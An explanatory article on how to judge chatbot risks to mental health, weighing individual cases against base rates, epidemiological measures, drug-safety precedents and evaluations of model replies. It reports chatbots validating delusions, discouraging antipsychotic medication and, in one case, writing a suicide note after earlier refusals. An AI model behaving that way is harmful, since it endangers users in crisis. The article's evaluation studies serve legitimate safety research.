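# Single harm cases and base rates in judging chatbot risks to mental health

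## What is the disagreement about?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue what a user types. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week for work, study and errands, and many also use them for help with depression, anxiety or thoughts of suicide. Families, clinicians and reporters have described people who died by suicide or became delusional after long exchanges with a chatbot. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause such harm, and people who argue about it rely on detailed accounts of individuals and on percentages that companies calculate across all their users.

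Sophie Rottenberg's death is one of the better documented individual cases. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of exchanges with ChatGPT on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with the US public broadcaster NPR, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes them. Most are about everyday matters such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to make the program act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it about suicidal thoughts that her human therapist didn't know about. The program urged her to seek professional help and gave her the number of the US crisis line, 988. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her,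 but wrote one the third time she asked.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". The log can't show whether Reiley is right, because it contains only what Rottenberg and the program wrote to each other, not what Rottenberg would have done that winter with no chatbot to talk to. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, so no court has examined the claim.

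In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". It reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. This is compatible with everything in the Rottenberg log, because a rare event in a very large population still happens to many people. NPR applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. A single death, however well documented, is also compatible with any rate above zero. OpenAI's phrase describes conversations, so it doesn't establish how many of those people came to harm or whether the chatbot played any part.

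### How the argument began

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might worsen delusions (fixed false beliefs) in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses contact with reality. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, he reasoned that the exchanges seem real and that few people understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoia. He had little else to support the idea. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he traces it to a "gut feeling" after trying ChatGPT himself.

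In 2025, the press reported many cases of delusions among chatbot users. Some of these people had a psychiatric history. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on one of them, a 56-year-old man whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT appears to have confirmed and whose case ended in death. Others had no such history. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with no earlier diagnosis who opened ChatGPT for his son's schoolwork and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Writers began to use the term "AI-associated psychosis", which is a descriptive label rather than a diagnosis, for delusions that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use.

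Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, thought Østergaard's 2023 hypothesis looked "uncomfortably prescient". Østergaard was more careful than some of his readers. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" because the hypothesis needed testing.

OpenAI released its percentages in October 2025. By the end of that year, clinicians were publishing findings about their own patients, and more papers followed in 2026. Aarhus University's *New research* reports 38 psychiatric patients in one Danish region whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is one of the first case reports (a clinician's published account of one patient) to include the chat itself. Meanwhile, bereaved families sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots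 had led to or supported suicides. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court has gathered some of the ChatGPT cases into one California proceeding.

### Three rates that people confuse

People who ask how dangerous chatbots are may be asking how often people in distress use them, how often chatbots answer such people badly, or how often chatbot use causes harm that would not otherwise have happened.

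Surveys partly answer the question about use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, reports that estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for their mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%, with few estimates for psychiatric patients. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's 0.15%, because asking for help with stress is much more common than writing explicitly about suicidal plans. The share of chatbot users who are suicidal is also different from the share of suicidal people who use chatbots. Heavy use by people in distress is not in itself evidence of harm, since it would also occur if chatbots mostly helped.

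Researchers study bad answers by writing test messages and grading the replies. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) gave each of three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages expressing psychotic thinking and 79 ordinary ones, and blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were higher for the psychotic messages than for the ordinary ones, 43 times higher with the free version and nine times higher with GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version.

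Those multiples describe replies to messages that researchers wrote. They do not measure anyone's risk of illness or how often real users get a bad reply. OpenAI's own tests use deliberately hard conversations, and the company likewise says their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic, but it did not give the starting level. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI also disagreed at times about what counts as a bad reply, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

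Neither the rate of use nor the rate of bad answers measures risk. A user may ignore a terrible reply or a sensible one, as Reiley thinks her daughter did with the chatbot's bulleted advice. Reiley's main charge is that the chatbot took the place of people who would have noticed, and this hardly depends on the quality of its replies. If she is right, a chatbot could pass every test of its answers and still leave some users worse off. Establishing how dangerous a chatbot is requires comparing what happens to users with what would have happened to the same people without it.

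### A worked example

Epidemiologists, who study how illness is distributed across populations, have terms for that comparison. In an imaginary country of two million adults, half used a certain chatbot last year and half did not. The two halves are alike in age, health, income and everything else that affects the risk of mental illness. The outcome is a first hospital admission for psychosis.

| | Users | Non-users |
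|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First admissions in the year | 260 | 200 |
| First admissions per 100,000 adults | 26 | 20 |

The 260 admissions among users are the *numerator*, the count of harmful events. The million users are the *denominator*. Using conversations or hours of use as the denominator would give a different rate. Dividing the admissions by the users gives the *incidence*, the rate of new cases in a period, which here is 26 per 100,000 a year. *Prevalence* includes all cases in a period, old and new. If 5,000 of the users had a psychotic disorder at some point in the year, its prevalence among them was 500 per 100,000, about nineteen times the incidence of first admissions. OpenAI's weekly percentages estimate prevalence, so they include people whose problems began long before they first used ChatGPT.

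The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in the population, regardless of the suspected cause. Here it is 460 admissions among two million adults, or 23 per 100,000. The *exposure* is the chatbot use whose effect is in question, here any use of one product within a year. This definition is crude, and a serious study would specify the version, amount and dates of use and check that the use came before the illness.

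*Excess risk* is the part of the users' risk that they would not have had without using the product. Because the two halves of this country are otherwise alike, it equals the users' risk minus the non-users' risk, which is 26 minus 20, or 6 per 100,000. That amounts to 60 extra admissions. The *relative risk* is the users' risk divided by that of comparable non-users, which is 26 divided by 20, or 1.3.

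All 260 admitted users might have left long and disturbing chat logs. But if the chatbot prevented no admissions, 200 of them would have been admitted anyway, so reporters could have found 200 patients with chat logs even if the chatbot had been harmless.

The example also separates two questions about cause. *General causation* is whether a product can cause a kind of harm. In this country it can, because chance would seldom produce a gap of 60 and nothing else distinguishes the groups. *Specific causation* is whether the product caused this person's harm. We can't tell from the table which of the 260 admissions the chatbot caused, or even how many. Excess risk is a net figure, so it can hide both injury and benefit. If the chatbot caused 100 admissions and prevented 40 by steering some people to a doctor in time, the totals would be the same.

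A doctor could practise for decades without noticing a hypothetical excess of 6 admissions a year per 100,000 users, but among 900 million users it would come to 54,000 admissions a year. So even if the harm turns out to be "extremely rare", as the conversations are, that would not settle the argument.

Published figures seldom share a denominator. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. They wrote that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The percentages are all small, but it is hard to see how else they converge,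 because they measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, whether or not they ever used a chatbot, while OpenAI's figures are shares of one week's users and messages. The Vanderbilt study also counted only patients whose clinicians noted that a chatbot had made them worse, which is a much narrower criterion than a possible sign of illness in a conversation.

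### Why the excess is unknown

To fill in the table with real numbers, researchers would need to count cases of illness among people whose chatbot use had been recorded and among similar people who did not use one. Finding a comparable second group is the hard part. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people into intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. If people in the first stages of psychosis are the ones who stay up all night with a chatbot, users will have more admissions than non-users even if the chatbot adds no risk.

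The broadest survey of the research so far is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* by Diel, Torous and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026). They selected 119 articles on harm from 3,137 search results. Theoretical papers discuss direct psychiatric harms, including suicidality and psychosis, but they judged it unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. Of 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented patients or standard questions. They wrote that the "harmful impact" of such replies on people "has not been quantified" and that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched".

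The most serious harms have the least evidence. Diel and colleagues found the strongest support for a comparatively mild effect, that people who hand mental work to a chatbot do worse on later tasks. Researchers could test that effect with experiments, but no ethics board would let them try to induce delusions. On AI-associated psychosis, the review found seven articles, of which six were theoretical and one tested chatbot replies. The review left out work on benefits, did not grade the quality of the studies and included papers that had not been peer reviewed. It cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good, and the lack of a known rate of harm does not suggest that the true rate is low.

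Two studies show how easily a simple comparison could mislead. One assessed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In the other, a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. A survey comparing heavy and light users would have found that heavy users fared worse, but would not have shown that the assigned conditions made no significant difference.

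A trial of that size also could not show whether chatbots affect the risk of psychosis, because at the invented country's base rate, 981 people would have only one first admission in a little over four years. John Torous, a co-author of the review, says in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers lack something more basic, a list of the harms that chatbots cause and a standard method for measuring them.

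## What can a single case prove?

Doctors usually learn of a new harm long before anyone can measure how common it is. A doctor sees something odd in a patient, suspects a drug or an infection, and publishes a case report so that others can look for the same thing. The report is meant to raise a *safety signal*, information suggesting a possible new harm that deserves investigation. Occasionally a handful of cases has come close to proof. Whether the chatbot cases can do the same depends on how far they share the features that made those few so strong.

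### Thalidomide and AIDS

In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a three-paragraph letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in New South Wales (reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride*, 2016). McBride had noticed multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, and the damage to the bones was especially striking. He asked whether any readers had seen the same.

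In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* (2003), the Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke explains that doctors noticed the limb defect because it was visible at a glance, had been "almost unheard of", and kept turning up after one new drug. The case against thalidomide rested on more than McBride's letter. The drug had left the British market two weeks before the letter, and the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had already begun collecting data. According to a history from Sydney University Press, Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the defect had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. He also compared the rate of the defect among users of the drug with the rate expected in the general population.

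The other famous alarm came in June 1981, when CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), a short report from the US public health agency, described five young men treated at three Los Angeles hospitals within about eight months. Two had died. All five had a lung infection that in the United States occurred almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems, and none had an obvious cause of immune weakness. Curran (1996), who had coordinated the official task force on the outbreak, called this the first published report about AIDS.

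The report's five cases were enough to reveal a new disease but not its cause. All five men had used inhalant drugs and had signs of infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that the editors discussed as a possible cause. The actual cause was HIV, which nobody had yet discovered, so a reader who blamed the drugs or cytomegalovirus would have been wrong.

How strongly a single case supports a suspected cause depends on how many such cases would occur without that cause. Suppose abnormalities like those McBride saw would occur in 1 baby in 1,000 without the drug and in 200 in 1,000 with it. A doctor who blamed the drug in every case where the mother had taken it would be right 199 times out of 200. In the worked example's imaginary country, users had 260 first admissions for psychosis and would have had 200 without the chatbot. A doctor there who blamed the chatbot for every admission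 would be right about 23% of the time, but would never learn for which ones.

Thalidomide also did its damage within months, so the doctor who prescribed it might deliver the baby and see the harm. A long delay does not always hide a harm, especially when the outcome is rare. Vandenbroucke recalls that the mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour suspected diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken during pregnancy two decades before. The tumour was so rare that there were few other possible causes. When the outcome is common, every month of delay adds more of them.

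Suicide and psychosis are common enough that psychiatrists deal with them routinely, and both have many causes, which often occur together. Neither has a form that appears only in chatbot users. Regulators had the same difficulty with antidepressants suspected of causing suicide. How common the exposure is also matters. Lenz's 41 out of 46 was strong evidence because most pregnant women had not taken thalidomide. If 41 of 46 young people with psychosis had used a chatbot, a psychiatrist could conclude very little from it, since most of the patients' healthy friends may use one too.

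### How often case reports turn out to be right

*In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) argues that case reports are highly sensitive to novelty. Larger studies can only test ideas that someone has already had, and those ideas often come from a clinician puzzled by one patient. The same sensitivity also produces false alarms. Readers can therefore accept Vandenbroucke's argument for publishing chatbot cases and taking them seriously without believing that the chatbot was the cause in each of them.

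In *Anecdotes That Provide Definitive Evidence* (2006), Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued that some single cases of drug harm need no confirmation because the injury itself shows what caused it. For instance, the drug may be deposited in the damaged tissue, or the injury may have a location or pattern that only the drug could produce. They also included damage that a physical or chemical test can trace to the drug, and infections from a contaminated product.

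No known feature of a delusion identifies a chatbot as its cause. The closest candidate is the delusion's content, such as a patient's belief that ChatGPT is testing her. But this is weak evidence, because people with psychosis have long built delusions around whatever technology they had.

Two studies followed up published reports of suspected drug reactions, and their results look contradictory. *Validity of Anecdotal Reports of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Geoffrey Venning, 1982) followed up first reports that major medical journals had printed in 1963. Venning judged 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports to be clearly correct. *Case Reports of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Yoon Loke and colleagues, 2006) traced 63 suspected reactions published in 1997. No one had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three.

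Venning asked whether the suspicions looked right after nearly two decades of further experience, while Loke's group asked whether anyone had properly checked them. A suspicion can be correct and remain untested for years. Venning's three quarters shouldn't be read as the chance that a given chatbot case is genuine, because editors had chosen those reports from among many, and the cause of a drug reaction that a doctor can watch come and go is easier to identify than the cause of a first psychotic episode.

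McBride's later career is a reason to judge a claim by its evidence rather than by who makes it. Around 1981 he tried to show that Debendox, another drug for morning sickness, also caused birth defects. According to UNSW Embryology, this ended in a case about falsified data, and the drug turned out not to cause birth defects.

### Stopping and restarting

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction can sometimes test this in a single patient. In *dechallenge*, they stop the drug and see whether the reaction fades. In *rechallenge*, the patient takes the drug again and they see whether the reaction returns. Rechallenge often happens by accident, because repeating a harm on purpose is rarely ethical. A rash that disappears without the drug and returns with it is good evidence, even in one person, that the drug is the cause, because the patient serves as their own comparison.

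In 1981 Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a questionnaire, in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*. Doctors answer ten questions and add up the points, for a total between −4 and 13. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

The scale was made for drugs, but applying it to a chatbot case shows where the evidence is weak. One of the most detailed cases comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, referred to as Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic.

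After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, Ms. A began using GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. She asked it about everyday things and whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night on this and became increasingly convinced that he had. Hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and believed she could communicate with him. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

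Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier medicines. Ms. A resumed using ChatGPT, which had since switched her to GPT-5. The delusions about her brother returned three months after the first illness, following poor sleep during air travel. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

Pierre and colleagues did not use the Naranjo scale. The table applies it to her first illness, treating the chatbot as the suspected drug. It gives scores for a generous reading and for a strict one, which gives no points where something else changed at the same time.

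| Question (points for yes / no) | Ms. A | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? (+1 / 0) | No | 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? (+2 / −1) | Yes, within about a day or two of heavy use | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? (+1 / 0) | It cleared in hospital, with drug treatment and without the stimulant | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return after restarting? (+2 / −1) | Yes, but her medicines and sleep had changed too | 0 | +2 |
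| Could other causes alone explain it? (−1 / +2) | Yes: sleep loss, the stimulant, a mood disorder | −1 | −1 |
| Did a placebo bring it back? (−1 / +1) | No equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? (+1 / 0) | No equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? (+1 / 0) | Conviction grew through the night, but so did sleeplessness | 0 | +1 |
| Had earlier exposure done the same? (+1 / 0) | She had not used chatbots before | 0 | 0 |
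| Does objective evidence confirm the event? (+1 / 0) | Clinicians observed it, but no laboratory test exists | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **6** |

The chatbot is a "possible" cause on one reading and a "probable" one on the other. The two readings differ by five points, three of which come from dechallenge (whether symptoms ease when exposure stops) and rechallenge (whether they return when it resumes). Ordinary good care spoiled both tests, because no hospital would withhold treatment from a psychotic patient to see whether taking away her phone was enough.

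Methylphenidate also scores 6 on the generous reading. Psychosis is a recognised side effect of stimulants, Ms. A was taking methylphenidate when she fell ill, her doctors stopped it before she recovered, and she relapsed after restarting it. The scale can't distinguish between possible causes that start and stop together.

The relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it first appears. In a proper rechallenge the patient takes the same drug again, but Ms. A used a different model the second time, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which they take as some support for the chatbot being a coincidence. The relapse could equally mean that the first episode had left her more vulnerable to a second.

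Sleep loss is the hardest item to score. It came before her first use of the chatbot and before both illnesses, so it is a strong rival explanation. But she also spent a second sleepless night using the chatbot. If the chatbot kept her awake, it harmed her partly through sleep loss. The scale deducts a point for an alternative cause but has no way to score a cause that acts through another.

A case from London also had several possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before she became manic and psychotic. "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it", she said afterwards. She had also been drinking caffeinated energy drinks, had a family history of affective disorder, and had probably had a viral infection. About two months later she became depressed and was diagnosed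 with bipolar disorder, which often begins in adolescence without chatbot use.

For suicide, doctors cannot use dechallenge or rechallenge at all. What remains is the order of events and a judgment about other causes.

### A case with a stronger suspect

Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. The behaviour had started when he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had slept about five hours in six nights and had been talking intensively to GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

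The paper calls the chatbot's contribution to his illness, "if any", speculative, and describes the drugs as the more likely explanation. Sleep deprivation, gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement were other possible causes. The paper still treats the chatbot as one of several factors that affected his behaviour, his cooperation with treatment and the decline in his mental state.

These positions are compatible because what started the episode is a separate question from what happened during it. In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript contains advice against the drug. The claim that the chatbot influenced his refusal is much narrower than "the chatbot made him psychotic", and it has better evidence, because the advice and the refusal concern the same drug and the patient himself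 connected them. That evidence isn't conclusive, since people in a manic state often refuse medication without encouragement.

Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping again and no longer using drugs. He was still mildly manic when he later entered a private unit, although the ban had remained in his plan. He then stopped olanzapine and kept improving, which if anything resembles an illness running its course.

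*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) makes a similarly narrow claim. The patient, aged 19, already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His team replaced his daily doses with a long-acting injection and helped him cut down on the chatbot. He got better over about three months, and his stability closely followed the injections. If the chatbot harmed him, a plausible explanation is that it led him to miss medication, which doctors can look for in other patients. But this team too changed the treatment and the chatbot use together, and lack of insight could have made him skip doses without the chatbot's encouragement.

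### What a chat log adds

In one respect these cases are better documented than most drug reactions. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a prescription, not that she swallowed the pills. A chat log contains the exposure word for word. It gives the order of events, which matters because a chatbot can't have planted an idea that the user brought to it. (Lawyers also use logs, to argue about what a company did and should have done.)

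Ms. A's log contains evidence both for and against blaming the chatbot for her delusions. She raised the question of her brother's digital self and asked ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later assured her, "You're at the edge of something." Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. The log supports a role in how the delusions grew and what they were about. It is weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, because she had been awake for two nights on a stimulant.

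The London man's chat log starts only after he had taken the drugs, so it cannot show what set off his symptoms. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it told him "You're not broken. You're expanding", and it said he had been detained because other people misread an awakening. He does not ask for this kind of support in the transcript, although Shah and Morrin note that he might have done so in a separate chat they never saw.

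Even a complete chat log leaves out most of a person's life, including sleep, drug use and what a friend said on the phone. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states may write similar things. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say least, while someone whose thoughts seem completely disconnected from reality may be no danger to anyone. No log, including Sophie Rottenberg's, can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

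In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs of real delusional conversations to model how each message affects those that follow. The strongest influence ran from a chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones. A chatbot that had once endorsed a false belief tended to keep doing so. Some of the conversations appeared to have started as role-play or fiction, a little like Ms. A's magical realism. These findings are evidence about how conversations go wrong, but the study modelled the next message, not whether anyone fell ill.

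### Does the recorded behaviour recur?

A chatbot differs from a drug in that researchers can give the same model the same words again and see how it responds. The man in London reported that after he recovered, he typed the same prompt into another developer's model, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. Controlled tests make such comparisons on a larger scale. They can show whether a disturbing reply was rare or typical for a model, and which other models tend to reply the same way.

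The simplest design uses single messages. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the *JAMA Psychiatry* test described earlier, used psychotic statements reflecting five kinds of symptom from a standard interview for psychosis risk, including suspiciousness and grandiosity. Each was paired with an ordinary statement of similar length and structure. The researchers entered every statement once into each chatbot version, in a fresh session, on two days in August 2025. Two clinicians scored each reply from 0 (appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate), and when their scores differed by one point, the lower score counted.

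The study tested GPT-4o, the model in both the UCSF and London logs, as well as the free version and GPT-5 Auto. GPT-4o's odds of a worse rating were about 14 times higher for psychotic statements than for ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 6 to 37). The estimate for GPT-5 Auto was 9 (4 to 21). The intervals overlap widely, and study author Amandeep Jutla says in Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, that the team saw no statistical difference between the two models. Grandiose statements drew worse replies than delusional ones, which fits the London log.

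Headlines described these odds ratios as "times more likely", which exaggerates the difference. In a hypothetical study where 10% of replies to ordinary messages and 80% of replies to psychotic ones were poor, poor replies would be eight times as likely for psychotic messages, but the odds ratio would be 36. Jutla thinks the actual study may still understate the problem, because it tested single messages, and models tend to get worse in long conversations like those in the reported cases.

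Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested longer conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), using a language model to play the user. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting characters talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the replies for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

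The nine chatbots were older and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.02, almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 was worst. Because Anthropic models had played the user and the judge, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except Grok. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, while those without any vulnerability drew significantly less concerning behaviour. Scores rose as conversations went on.

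An experiment on the conversations themselves gave the most informative evidence about cause. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue alongside an unaltered copy. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the altered version, and a difference of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale persisted over five further exchanges. So a bad reply does help to produce later bad replies, as seemed likely from the logs. A patient's log can't show what would have happened after a different reply, as this experiment does. However, the result applies only to the chatbot's text, and the user was simulated by a program.

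There is reason for some caution about the scores. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated only modestly with the automated judge's (0.49), though the clinicians agreed with one another even less (0.41). Microsoft AI paid for this part of the work and employs one of the authors, and its own chatbot was not among the nine tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". That may be fair for the variety of failures, since 30 characters can't cover every patient. It is hard to accept for their frequency, because the simulated users, unlike most real ones, were instructed to provoke a failure.

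In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closest to rerunning actual cases. From the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbot use, mostly with GPT-4o, they took 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long. In each, the original chatbot had shown a behaviour they were studying, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. They gave newer models the real conversation up to each of the user's messages and scored the new reply. They did not add that reply to the conversation, which continued with the original chatbot's reply.

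| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 70.0% |
| Relationship talk, such as romantic affinity | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% | 53.4% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% | 11.6% |

The most instructive comparison is between the first two columns. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it produced far less delusional content when it was given the same messages again. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked passages in which things had gone wrong, and a second set of replies will usually be less extreme. Published cases are selected in the same way, since a conversation gets into a journal or a newspaper because of its worst replies. The original conversations may also have involved ChatGPT's memory feature or hidden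 instructions that the rerun lacked. Even so, half of the rerun replies contained delusional content, so the behaviour in the logs was not a rare accident for conversations like these.

Newer models should therefore also be compared with the rerun, not the original logs. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on that comparison. OpenAI's earlier progress was uneven, as GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Longer histories made responses worse. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. The scoring is imperfect, since the automated judge matched human annotators about 78% of the time.

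Tests with invented scripts also show that the length and course of a conversation matter, but their results for particular models conflict. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an escalating conversation about living in a computer simulation, at its start, at 50 exchanges and at its full length of 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst group, among models that actively helped to build the delusion. Yet the same model had ranked first of eight in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), which used scripts of 12 messages. A model's good score on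 one script is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another, and even weaker evidence of how it will respond to a particular person's three months of messages.

None of these experiments can show what a better reply would have done for the user. DelusionEval used real users' messages, but the messages were fixed, so even when the chatbot disagreed, the user's next message still responded as if it had agreed. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, the user could react to a changed reply but was simulated by a language model, which cannot lose sleep or become psychotic.

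## How have similar alarms about medicines turned out?

Doctors have often had to ask whether a medicine made a patient suicidal or only failed to help someone who was already unwell. Single cases seldom answer this, because people tend to start a medicine when they feel bad. For several drugs, researchers have since compared large groups of people who took the medicine with similar people who did not, and the results show how reliable the first cases were as evidence.

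### From six patients to 24 trials

*Emergence of Intense Suicidal Preoccupation During Fluoxetine Treatment* (Teicher, Glod and Cole, 1990) described six depressed patients who developed intense, violent suicidal thoughts while taking fluoxetine (Prozac), then a new antidepressant. The thoughts began on average 26 days after the patients started the drug, and none had been actively suicidal at the start. After they stopped taking it, the thoughts took about four weeks to ease and, in most of the patients, nearly three months to go away completely.

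Teicher and colleagues considered other explanations. The depression might have worsened, but all six patients had been depressed before without being so violently suicidal. Something upsetting might have happened, but no patient could give a reason. Four of the six were taking other medicines, which might have contributed. Unusually for a case report, the paper also gives a rate. The reaction had occurred in 3.5% of the patients they had treated with fluoxetine (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.5%), which implies they had treated about 170.

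Teicher and colleagues counted six patients who became suicidal out of 170 on the drug, but they had no comparison group. The six had long psychiatric histories, and three had made earlier suicide attempts or gestures. Nobody knew how many of the 170 would have become suicidal on a different drug, or on none. Teicher and colleagues wrote that only more surveillance could show whether this was "a widespread or valid concern".

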